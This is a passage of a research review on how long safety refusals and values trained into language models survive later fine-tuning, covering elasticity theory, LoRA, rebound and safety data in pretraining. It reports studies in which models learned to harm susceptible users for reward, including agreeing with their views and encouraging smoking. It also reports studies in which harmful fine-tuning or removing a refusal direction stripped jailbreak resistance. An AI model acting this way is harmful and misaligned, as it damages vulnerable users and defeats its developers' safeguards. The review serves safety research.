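Values can also survive later training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that Llama and Qwen models expressed on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. Supervised fine-tuning set these positions quickly. In one Llama model trained on real user conversations, the average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, and nearly all of that rise happened in the first 9% of training.

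The researchers then trained the models on two standard sets of human or AI preferences, using three algorithms. They describe the resulting changes as minimal, and for abortion no average probability moved by more than 0.13. But support for action on climate change rose by as much as 0.27 with one of the algorithms.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the general stability to the data. In the standard preference datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style but took the same position, so training on them was close to unrelated training with respect to values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers took opposite sides, DPO raised one Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. That dataset taught the new position directly, so the change is not decay.

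The training algorithm also mattered. On the same data, PPO, a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, barely changed the model's position on immigration. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes, so the penalty helped here, unlike in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The two results are compatible, because a penalty can make more difference when the reward favours a change in the behaviour under study.

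### Does LoRA reduce decay?

LoRA generally learns less than training all the weights, but also forgets less. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found this when comparing the two methods on maths and code. It measured forgetting with tests of general knowledge and reasoning, so the result concerns pretrained abilities.

Marek and colleagues later fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on maths text with LoRA and with ordinary training, and found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. However, they used the same low learning rate for every method, and LoRA usually needs a higher one. The result shows that a method can learn less and still forget more, but it doesn't show that LoRA generally forgets more.

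For refusals, LoRA seems to delay the loss rather than prevent it, as it did for Guo and colleagues' Llama model. In Bach and colleagues' four-task runs, which also used LoRA, ordinary training left Llama 3.1 8B with an average attack success rate of 44.2%.

A variant called O-LoRA did better in those runs. It keeps the weight changes for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks, so that they interfere less. With O-LoRA, the average attack success rate was 23.3% for Llama and 16.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary LoRA gave 36.7% on Qwen. But O-LoRA also lowered Qwen's average task score from 59.1% to 55.7%.

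### When the reward favours harmful answers

On-policy training does not protect a behaviour that the reward works against. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to satisfy simulated users. Harmful responses, such as encouragement to start smoking, could satisfy half of the users, but the models could also earn high rewards safely, for example by asking questions. Because this training is related to safety, any loss of safety is not purely decay.

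The effect of model size depended on the setting. When the chatbot acted as a therapist, larger models learned less harmful behaviour towards the susceptible users, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and harm. Larger models learned more harmful behaviour when the chatbot gave advice as a general assistant (+0.81) and when it discussed politics (+0.72), where the harm was telling users what they already believed.

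The researchers traced the cause of the reversal by changing the advice setting step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer than smaller ones only after the researchers also described the vulnerable users explicitly and removed the differences in writing style that had identified them. Larger models seem better at noticing both a reason for caution and which users want approval.

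Safety training still offered some protection. In the therapy setting, chat models with around 7 billion parameters showed little or no harm, while two base models of that size, which had no safety training, became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. If a model almost never gives harmful answers, reinforcement learning has few of them to reward. But the protection was hard to judge in advance. Qwen chat models with 4 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters all started out treating susceptible users no worse than other users. The 4-billion-parameter model still looked safe halfway through training, but by the end it was doing more harm than much smaller models.

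## Does more original fine-tuning make a behaviour last longer?

The few experiments with harmless later data suggest that more original fine-tuning helps a behaviour last somewhat longer, and that more varied fine-tuning helps too. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a fine-tuned model tends to return towards its pretraining distribution when trained further, a hypothesis it calls elasticity. It reports that models with more fine-tuning return faster, but the later training data in its experiments opposed the original behaviour.

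### The theory of elasticity

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because likely tokens can have short codes. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The total code length is the training loss in different units. Ji and colleagues therefore measure how well a model has learned a dataset by the compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length.

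They treat a model that has been through several stages of training as a compressor of all the datasets at once. The argument has four steps:

- Each dataset is a branching tree of possible texts, with a probability for every path. A model of limited size captures only the top levels of the tree.
- In the combined data, the probability of each path is an average over the datasets, weighted by their sizes.
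- The compression rate on one dataset depends on how well these averaged probabilities fit that dataset.
- To compare datasets, Ji and colleagues use a normalised compression rate, log *M* minus the compression rate, where *M* is the number of endpoints in the shortened tree.

They then add a small amount of later data and calculate how the normalised rates change:

change for the alignment data ≈ *k* × change for the pretraining data

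Here *k* is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data, and the relation holds up to a constant factor. If a model learned from 3 trillion tokens in pretraining and from 10,000 alignment examples of 200 tokens each, or 2 million tokens, *k* is 1.5 million. A change of 0.0000001 in the pretraining rate would then correspond to a change of about 0.15 in the alignment rate. With 1,000 alignment examples, *k* would be 15 million.

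An example with two possible responses shows where the ratio comes from. Suppose 10% of the responses to harmful requests in the pretraining data are refusals, compared with 90% in the alignment data, and there is 99 times as much pretraining data. A model trained on both together would refuse 0.99 × 10% + 0.01 × 90% = 10.8% of the time. If later data lowers this to 10.7%, the loss on the alignment data rises by 0.0083, while the loss on the pretraining data falls by only 0.00008. The rise is about 100 times the fall, close to the ratio of the dataset sizes. The joint model already fits the larger dataset almost perfectly, so a small shift barely changes the loss on that dataset.

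The example also shows the main weakness of the proof, which assumes that the model learns from all the data together. But developers fine-tune after pretraining, and the resulting chat model may refuse 98% of harmful requests, not 10.8%. The theorem doesn't describe how such a model changes from one update to the next. The proof also assumes that the datasets are independent, that their path probabilities follow the same heavy-tailed (Pareto) distribution, and that there is much less later data than alignment data. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation.

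The direction of the change is also a problem. In the two-response example, later data with more refusals would have improved the fit to the alignment data. Under the theorem, the normalised rate rises for both datasets, which Ji and colleagues interpret as worse compression. But they define that rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rise should mean better compression.

The theory also does not clearly predict that more fine-tuning makes a behaviour fade faster. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, with larger datasets as stiffer springs. A given force stretches a stiff spring less, so adding alignment data should make the alignment spring stretch less. The claim that more fine-tuning makes a behaviour fade faster therefore depends on their experiments.

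### Resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two parts of elasticity. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution, and rebound is a fine-tuned model's tendency to return quickly to that distribution.

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on general instructions, truthful answers or safe answers, saving a copy after each third of the data. Each copy answered a set of new prompts. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forwards), and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backwards). Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. For the first two copies of Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. In the closest comparison, it was 0.1719 backwards and 0.1721 forwards.

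This is weak evidence of a pull towards pretraining. The earlier copies' answers may have been more predictable, which would lower the loss for any model trained on them. The experiment also measured how easily a model imitates an earlier version of itself, not whether it drifts back when trained on something else.

In the rebound experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B to write positive film reviews or to answer safely. They used 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive or safe examples, then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 negative or unsafe ones. A classifier measured the share of positive reviews, and another model scored the safety of the answers. Models with more of the original training scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and levelled off at a lower point.

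Models with more original training could have fallen faster partly because they had gained more from fine-tuning, so losing the same share of that gain meant losing more points. This cannot explain why they also ended lower. Another possibility is that training on 10,000 positive reviews teaches a model to write reviews in general, so it learns to write negative ones more easily.

The rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the behaviour faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern with more pretraining when they compared versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens. In additional tests on film reviews, they found the same trend between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens, and some rebound in a 72-billion-parameter model. But larger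 and longer-trained models may simply learn faster from any examples, including the negative ones. By contrast, Ramasesh and colleagues' image networks forgot a fine-tuned task less after longer pretraining.

In all of these rebound tests, the later data opposed the behaviour. Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training models on negative reviews and then positive ones, and again found a rebound, so the new data determined which way the models moved. The formal definition of elasticity requires only that some much smaller dataset can return the model close to its original state, and that dataset can be one chosen to undo the fine-tuning. The experiments show that relatively few examples can reverse a fine-tuned behaviour, but not that a heavily trained behaviour fades faster under unrelated training.

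Bach et al. and Padmanabhan et al. found some signs of a return towards pretraining with harmless data. But neither study varied the amount of original fine-tuning, so they don't test whether more of it speeds up the return.

### Changing only the amount

The most direct test is in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. The researchers gave Llama 2 base models safety training on 1,000, 5,000 or about 7,700 examples, then fine-tuned them on harmless tasks and, separately, on harmful ones. Models with more safety training tended to be safer afterwards. This supports the view that more original training makes a behaviour last longer, but a model can end up safer because it started safer, without keeping a larger share of what it learned.

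Guo and colleagues' experiments had similar results. After the same harmless training, their version of Llama trained on about 10,000 refusals answered 59.6% of harmful requests, compared with 85.7% for the version trained on 256. The larger set helped, but the model still answered most harmful requests. Adding DPO safety training to Meta's own chat model barely reduced the rise in the attack success rate.

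*Luo and colleagues'* comparison of BLOOMZ with its base model is less useful here, because it compared instruction tuning with none at all.

More fine-tuning has diminishing returns partly because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the trained answer approaches 1. Repeating the same refusals therefore changes the model less each time. Examples that the model still gets wrong should have more effect.

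Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied the length of the original training more closely, though their later training opposed the original rather than being unrelated to it. They trained base models briefly on Alpaca so that the models could follow instructions, then on safe answers to harmful requests for up to 1,024 updates, and finally on unsafe answers. Safety returned quickly to its starting level however long the safety training had lasted, but the researchers don't report the faster return that Ji and colleagues found.

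Longer original training did have a lasting effect. For each model, Huang and colleagues found the point where training on the unsafe data had returned its safety score to the starting level. They then measured the probability it gave to the original safe answers. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. The typical probability is a geometric mean.

| Updates on safe answers | Average log-probability per token | Typical probability per token |
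|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.380 | 25.2% |
| 128 | −1.148 | 31.7% |
| 256 | −1.106 | 33.1% |
| 512 | −1.072 | 34.2% |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | 35.2% |

The models behaved about equally safely, but those with longer safety training still assigned higher probability to the safe answers. They also relearned the safe behaviour faster when the researchers repeated the safety training. Models trained on positive reviews, negative reviews or misaligned advice also relearned faster if their original training had been longer. More original training can therefore have a larger lasting effect on a model even when it does not keep the behaviour visible for longer.

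More than two-thirds of the total increase had occurred after 128 updates. Some of this early increase may be unrelated to safety, because the model with no safety training had not seen the unsafe answers either. The other models had trained on two sets of answers to the same kind of request, so they may have become better at predicting text on those subjects.

Huang and colleagues argue that elasticity alone cannot explain this trace. A pull towards the pretraining distribution would explain why the old behaviour returns, but not the differences that depend on how long the earlier training lasted. But their results do not rule out elasticity, because a model could move most of the way back to that distribution and still keep some of what it learned.

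Repeating the original training at intervals may be a better way to make a behaviour last. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* (2019) trained image networks on a growing series of tasks, retraining the old ones each time it added a new one. The researchers fitted the loss of each old task with an exponential curve:

accuracy after *t* batches of new training = α × exp(−β*t*)

Here α is the starting accuracy and β is the rate of forgetting. If β halves, accuracy takes twice as long to fall by any given share. Tasks that the network had relearned more often were more resistant to forgetting. But each repetition also added training, so the result doesn't show whether the spacing mattered. The experiment also used image networks, not pretrained language models.

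### Varied answers and stock refusals

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why the variety of the original data should matter. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the new data, which they call the driving force, and lowers the probability of the answers the model currently gives, which they call the rebound force. If a model always refuses in the same words, the rebound force acts entirely on that one answer.

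In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force on refusals is:

rebound force = −*S* × Σ*p*² + (1 − *S*) × Σ*q*²

*S* is the chance that the model refuses. Each *p* is the probability of one refusal when the model refuses, and each *q* is the probability of one compliant answer when it doesn't. Suppose *S* is 0.9 and the model has 100 equally likely compliant answers, so Σ*q*² is 0.01. If the model has a single refusal, Σ*p*² is 1 and the force is −0.899. If it has ten equally likely refusals, Σ*p*² is 0.1 and the force is only −0.089.

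The full formula multiplies both forces by *S* × (1 − *S*), which is 0.09 when the model refuses 90% of the time and 0.0099 when it refuses 99%. The rebound force grows slightly as refusals become more likely, but for a model with one stock refusal, the predicted loss from the first step is still about eight times smaller at 99% than at 90%. The formula therefore suggests that stronger original training should slow the early decline.

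This version treats each answer as a single token and assumes that training on one request affects all others equally, though unrelated data may affect refusals much less. Huang and colleagues could not measure the forces directly in a large model, so they tested only whether less varied training led to faster decay.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of safe responses to the same harmful requests. The first set used a single sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second used ten such sentences. The third used full responses written by Qwen3-8B, and the fourth contained those responses rewritten in ten styles, such as playful, technical and poetic. They then trained the models on either unsafe answers or the harmless instructions in Alpaca.

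Less varied refusals faded faster in both cases. The models with more varied training also started with higher safety scores, but their refusals still faded more slowly when the researchers compared models at the same safety level. The results fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that fixed refusals survived harmless training less well than responses written for each request.

The Alpaca result is some of the best evidence that the original data affects decay under harmless training, but it has three limitations. The safety test used the same requests as the original training, so the models may have lost memorised responses more than a general tendency to refuse. Every model had also trained on Alpaca before its safety training, so the later stage repeated familiar data, which may have sped up the return to the earlier behaviour. The sets also differed in more than variety, because a written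 explanation is longer than a stock apology and closer to an ordinary Alpaca answer. A cleaner test would train some models on one long refusal and others on many different refusals of the same length, then train them all on data they had never seen.

The subject matter of the original data also matters. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* found that safety behaviour was less durable when the safety data resembled the later tasks, even when the safety datasets were the same size. A developer who adds only examples similar to the expected later data may therefore gain less durability than the number of added examples suggests.

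*Antibody* (2026) instead changes the training objective. Its safety training is designed to reach a region where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss on harmful examples, so that later harmful training progresses more slowly. The method is a defence against data that opposes the behaviour, so its success would not show how much it slows decay under unrelated data.

### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

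The kind of training may also matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), OpenAI researchers tested whether reinforcement learning could make good behaviour more persistent. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model then generated realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for judging the response.

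These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the usual mixture made up the rest. The researchers compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual mixture alone, using the same amount of computation. The model with trait training scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. With the same conversations, the model improved significantly on seven of the ten tests the researchers examined when they rewarded beneficial behaviour, but on none when they rewarded general helpfulness.

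To test persistence, the researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. They did the same to a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | No reinforcement learning | Trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, on medical conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
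| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour guidelines | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Trait training helped only modestly on the medical tests, where the new data directly taught worse answers. It did much more to limit the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects. On the alignment questions, the gap between the two models widened by 0.39 during the harmful fine-tuning.

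The comparison doesn't show that trait training caused the difference, because the other model had no reinforcement learning. The trait-trained model received more training overall, by a different method and on different data. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might also make good behaviour harder to remove.

A separate test with harmful prompts did include the proper control, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When the models were told to act as a source of bad medical advice, the control lost an average of 0.25 points across five health tests, while the trait-trained model lost 0.12. Both improved by about the same amount when told to give careful advice. This is better evidence that trait training itself had an effect, but a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the test provides little evidence about how the behaviour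 would survive later training.

Fine-tuning the ordinary model on the same bad medical advice would show whether the traits caused the difference. Training both models on chemistry text or maths problems would then show whether the protection also slows fading under unrelated training. So far, the experiment shows that a model given one combination of additional training resisted harmful data better than a model given none.

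## Does a behaviour last longer if it is taught during pretraining?

In small models, a fine-tuned skill or behaviour often survives later training better if pretraining included related material. But the benefit varies between behaviours, and starting as early as possible is not always best. The simplest method is early exposure, mixing some of the data for a later fine-tuning stage into pretraining. The model still goes through that stage afterwards.

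### Equal scores after post-training, unequal retention

Feng and colleagues tested early exposure with their two small models. They pretrained the 135-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens and the 1-billion-parameter model on about 20 billion. Two of their four pipelines teach the behaviour of following FLAN instructions, then train on chemistry or music. The other two teach knowledge of music, then train on chemistry or FLAN.

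The mixing fraction, λ, is the share of the post-training dataset that is also included in the pretraining data. With a dataset of 300 million tokens, a λ of 0.5 means mixing 150 million of them into the web text. At a λ of 1, the highest value tested, the post-training data made up only about 3% of the smaller model's pretraining text.

In the first experiment, Feng and colleagues post-trained each model on music until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving, so that no model's post-training was cut short. They then trained the models on chemistry. The loss on music was almost the same for every λ before the chemistry training, but afterwards it was lower for models that had seen more of the music data in pretraining. Models that perform equally well at release can therefore differ in how much they forget during later training.

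A higher λ also meant more training on music in total. To separate timing from amount, Feng and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every model was trained on each music token exactly once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving data into pretraining now made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the chemistry training.

Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the data between pretraining and post-training. Their evidence is clear against saving it all for post-training but weaker against putting it all into pretraining, because they also report that the final loss fell consistently as more data moved into pretraining. A developer would still want to keep some data back, since a λ of 1 leaves nothing for post-training and gives the worst immediate performance.

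They then varied the learning rate and other settings, and compared the best combinations of old and new performance each approach could reach. At 135 million parameters, early exposure improved these combinations in all four pipelines, and it helped with both LoRA and ordinary post-training. In a 1-billion-parameter test, the ranking of the methods was visible after 6% of the later training and did not change after that.

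The results for instruction-following are less consistent. At 1 billion parameters, early exposure to FLAN did not noticeably improve how well the model retained it. Early exposure did help with Tulu 3, a newer mixture that includes chat, maths, code and safety data. The experiments on the mixing fraction and the fixed budget used only music, so the most carefully controlled evidence concerns subject knowledge acquired in fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues also measured only loss, not behaviour.

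In the smaller model, replaying general web text during post-training, in an amount equal to 1% of the post-training data, added to the benefit. So did dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units at each step so that the model cannot depend too heavily on a few of them. At 1 billion parameters, dropout still improved retention of the post-trained skill but often raised the loss on web text. Replay alone made little difference to the skill at that size, even at 10%, but combining it with dropout gave the best results.

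Feng and colleagues also looked for the same effect in OLMo 2 7B, a finished model whose pretraining they could not change. They trained its fine-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much worse it became at predicting 50,000 of its own fine-tuning examples. It forgot least about the examples that the base model already predicted well. Among examples that the fine-tuned model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, those familiar to the base model were forgotten about a quarter as much as unfamiliar ones. This is only a correlation, since familiar examples may also differ in other ways, such as being simpler.

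### Why features that later training never uses survive

Feng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model, a linear network with two layers. Each stage of training calls for certain features at certain strengths:

- Invariant features have the same strength in every stage. They stand for general language skills.
- Inconsistent features are active in every stage, but the post-training data calls for a different strength from the web text and the later data.
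- Specialised features are active only in the post-training data.

The strength of a feature is the product of two weights, one in each layer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can change. Web text never activates the specialised features, so ordinary pretraining leaves their weights at zero and post-training cannot strengthen them. Post-training must instead change the inconsistent features, which later training changes back.

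If pretraining includes some post-training data, the model can start learning specialised features early. When this data makes up a share α of the pretraining text, and a specialised feature has strength β in it, the feature's effective strength during pretraining is α × β. Networks of this kind learn stronger features first, so the model learns the feature before pretraining ends only if α × β is large enough.

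Suppose the cut-off is 0.4 and β is 5. A share of 5% gives an effective strength of 0.25, which is too weak, but a share of 10% gives 0.5, so the model learns the feature. If β were 20, a share of just over 2% would be enough.

The example now adds one inconsistent feature, whose ideal strength is 1 for web text and the later data but 3 for the post-training data. The loss on the post-training data is the sum of the squared differences between the model's strengths and the ideal ones, which are 3 for the inconsistent feature and 5 for the specialised one. Each pair of strengths in the table lists the inconsistent feature first.

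| | No early exposure | 10% early exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths after pretraining | 1 and 0 | 1.2 and 0.5 |
| Loss after pretraining | 29 | 23.5 |
| Strengths after post-training | 3 and 0 | 3 and 5 |
| Loss after post-training | 25 | 0 |
| Strengths after later training | 1 and 0 | 1 and 5 |
| Loss after later training | 29 | 4 |

Later training raises both losses by 4 because it resets the inconsistent feature. Without early exposure, post-training had lowered the loss by only those 4 points, so retention is 0. With early exposure, retention is 0.83. The later data never activates the specialised feature, so its gradient is exactly zero and the feature survives.

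In this example, early exposure also gives a much lower loss immediately after post-training, whereas Feng and colleagues' real models reached the same loss with and without it. The example is also simpler than a real network, where almost any feature may be of some use on later data, and weight decay shrinks even weights that receive no gradient.

The formal theorem goes further than the example and concludes that a model with early exposure forgets nothing, but its assumptions contradict each other. One requires the specialised feature to be stronger than the inconsistent one in the mixed pretraining data. Another requires post-training to change the inconsistent feature by more than twice the specialised feature's strength, which makes the inconsistent feature stronger in any mixture. The example needs neither assumption, because its model can learn both features.

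### Teaching values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to teach a model its values throughout pretraining. Their constitution listed 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and power. A language model wrote a first-person reflection, in light of the constitution, on each of about 51 million pretraining documents, roughly 10% of the total. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

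The researchers inserted each reflection partway through its document, after a special marker. Post-training used the same marker to introduce the assistant's replies, so the model was trained on text in the assistant's voice long before it was trained on conversations. This is a looser form of early exposure than Feng and colleagues', because the reflections express the same values as the post-training data but are not taken from it.

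The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One had reflections in its training data from the first token, one had them only in midtraining, and one had them in both stages. Two comparison models were trained without reflections, and one of these also did not learn from harmful documents. All five then received the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, 10% of which began with safety-related prompts.

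Before any later training, the two models that had seen reflections from the start did best on both tests of values. In the first test, models had to pick which of four actions fitted the constitution. The second measured how often they preferred a risky action, such as deceiving someone, in moral dilemmas. The model with reflections from the first token chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, and 19 points less often than the model with reflections only in midtraining. However, the midtraining-only model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) at least as well as the models that had seen reflections from the start.

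The advantage on the dilemmas still depended on suitable post-training. It did not appear when Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary answers instead of answers written in the voice of the reflections. But post-training did not have to cover every principle. In one test, they removed all fine-tuning examples that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained with reflections from the start still cited that article, on average 21% as often as when those examples were included, while the ordinary model never did.

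To test decay, Minder and colleagues trained each finished model on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry. Values weakened in every model, but the two that had seen reflections from the start still scored higher than the others on both tests. Refusals weakened much more, with the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Starting early did not clearly prevent this.

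The researchers repeated the chemistry training with 3,000 safety examples from the original fine-tuning mixed in, equal to 5% of the chemistry data. The attack success rate was then about 2% for every model, and most of the decline in values disappeared. The examples demonstrated the desired values as well as refusals, because a model following the constitution had written the answers.

After the same chemistry training, the models taught with reflections still led the comparison models on values, so some of the reflections' effect survived. But they had also led before the chemistry training, so this result does not show that their values decayed more slowly.

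The size of the decline is also uncertain, because the chemistry training damaged the models' ability to answer with a single letter. In a sample of 60 questions, the ordinary model's total probability on the four answer letters fell from 86% to 12%. Minder and colleagues therefore changed the test of the constitution so that the model completed a sentence naming the best option. After chemistry training, the model with reflections from the first token scored between 55% and 57% with various sentence openings, compared with 40.1% when it answered by letter, so about 15 points of its apparent loss of values came from losing the answer format.

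### Why did values last better than refusals?

One likely reason is that the models learned refusals and values mainly at different stages. When Minder and colleagues raised the share of safety prompts in fine-tuning from 0% to 60%, resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply with the first few per cent, while values hardly changed. If refusals came mostly from post-training and values mostly from pretraining, the chemistry data may have undone more of the post-training. Elasticity would predict the same pattern.

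Two other interventions affected refusals more than values. Minder and colleagues edited the weights to remove a direction of internal activity associated with refusing, and separately replaced the chat template with a plain one. Each change eliminated most of the models' resistance to jailbreaks, but the models that had seen reflections from the start still scored best on both tests of values.

The tests may exaggerate the contrast. The values tests compare the probabilities of fixed options, so a model's values can weaken considerably before its preferred option changes. The refusal test counts a request as answered if any of five sampled responses is harmful. If each response had a 10% chance of being harmful, the measured attack success rate would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If every request were equally likely to succeed, attack success rates of 20% and 60% would mean that only about 4% and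 17% of responses were harmful.

The linear theory suggests another possible reason. Answering chemistry questions probably uses whatever part of the network determines how a reply begins, which is close to where Guo and colleagues found that refusals break down. It may rely much less on whatever part weighs honesty against other goals. No experiment has separated these explanations. Testing values in free-form answers would help, but Minder and colleagues found that models of this size often hedged or refused when asked to answer the dilemmas in their own words.

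### Can pretraining protect refusals?

Other pretraining data has protected refusals better. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, compared two 1.7-billion-parameter base models, SmolLM2 and SafeLM. SmolLM2 had ordinary pretraining. SafeLM's developers had rewritten harmful web text in its pretraining data, turning some into explanations of the dangers and the worst into dialogues in which an assistant refuses. Both models then had the same safety post-training, followed by fine-tuning on school maths problems (GSM8K). The average attack success rate rose by 11.6 percentage points for SmolLM2, while SafeLM largely kept its refusals.

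SafeLM's pretraining contained refusals, whereas Minder and colleagues' reflections mostly commented on documents. A model may need to see the behaviour itself in pretraining, not just the values behind it. But the later training also differed, and school maths may weaken a behaviour less than 60,000 chemistry examples do.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same kinds of rewritten text to study timing. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or not at all. Until then, each model saw only web text rated safe. All the models then had the same post-training, which included refusals, and one pass through GSM8K.

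With ordinary sampling, the model that first saw safety data after 20% of pretraining was the safest after the maths training. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language first, so that it can connect the safety data to concepts it already has.

Starting immediately worked best when the model generated answers with a different method, called SafeBeam. The researchers inserted a special tag at random points in harmful pretraining text, which taught the model to predict the tag when text was harmful. When answering a request, the model develops ten possible responses in parallel and discards the half that seem most likely to lead to the tag. An earlier start gives the model more practice at predicting the tag, which probably makes this filter more accurate.

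An earlier start also meant more safety data, so these experiments do not fully separate the effects of timing and amount. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so the amount cannot fully explain the results. However, the variation they report comes from sampling each model's answers several times, which does not show how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining.

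### The last data before post-training

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found a benefit from safety data at the very end of pretraining in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a version of OLMo 2 1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source, such as ordinary web text, maths or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers.

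All six copies were then taught to refuse with the same supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards, their scores for refusals, instruction-following and general ability were within about one point of each other. Finally, Lu and colleagues trained them with DPO on 60,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers to general requests. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell during DPO on three sets of harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

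| Test | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Overall | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The safety text reduced the loss of refusals by about a quarter, even though it had not raised the refusal rate beforehand. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of hidden difference with music, but here it concerns a fine-tuned behaviour. DPO on general preferences may also have rewarded compliance a little. The benefit appeared again when Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the models to find greatest common divisors, a task less related to refusing.

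The content and order of the data both mattered. The other four sources gave little or no protection, including one made up of text about how AI systems should behave. When the researchers trained copies on both safety text and filtered web text, the protection depended on the safety text coming last.

This seems to conflict with the case for an early start, but the experiments made different comparisons. Feng and colleagues compared some exposure during pretraining with none, not early exposure with late. Minder and colleagues compared early with late, and found that an early start mattered for values but that midtraining was enough for resisting jailbreaks, at least before the chemistry training. For refusals, the evidence for including safety data somewhere in pretraining is therefore clearer than the evidence for including it from the start.

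The effect Lu and colleagues found also depended on how much pretraining came before it. Their 500 million tokens of safety text equalled about 1% of the earlier training. When that share was a few hundredths of a per cent, the protection almost disappeared. A model pretrained on trillions of tokens would therefore probably need far more safety text at the end.

### Scale and cost

These experiments used small models by current standards, and their results conflict on how the benefit changes with model size. Feng and colleagues found a clear benefit for FLAN at 135 million parameters but not at 1 billion. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, the advantage over the ordinary model on moral dilemmas grew from about 2 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 18 at 3 billion, but the larger model had also trained on five times as much text. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that gains from pretraining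 persisted through post-training in models with 6.9 billion parameters, though OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that the study did not test frontier models.

Preparing the data can take more compute than training on it. Minder and colleagues used about 13,000 GPU-hours to write the reflections, roughly twice the 6,300 they needed to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. Developers can reuse the reflections, so writing them would take a smaller share of the total compute for a larger model or a series of models. But a developer who wants to add new values from the first token has to repeat all of pretraining.

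Teaching a behaviour during pretraining can also cause overfitting if the dataset is small. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* studied models that saw the same specialised text many times during pretraining. Adding 300 million tokens of music data from the start of pretraining worked well. With 30 million, this repeated the data so often that the model overfitted, and adding it only in the last 20 billion of 200 billion tokens worked better. With 3 million, even the late start caused too much overfitting. The paper measured how well the models learned the subject, not how long they retained it, but many refusal datasets are small enough to cause the same problem.

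Safety pretraining may also reduce general ability. After the same post-training, SafeLM scored much lower than SmolLM2 on tests of knowledge, common sense and maths. But Sam and colleagues found no such drop when they varied only the safety data in their own models, so other differences between SafeLM and SmolLM2 may explain the gap.

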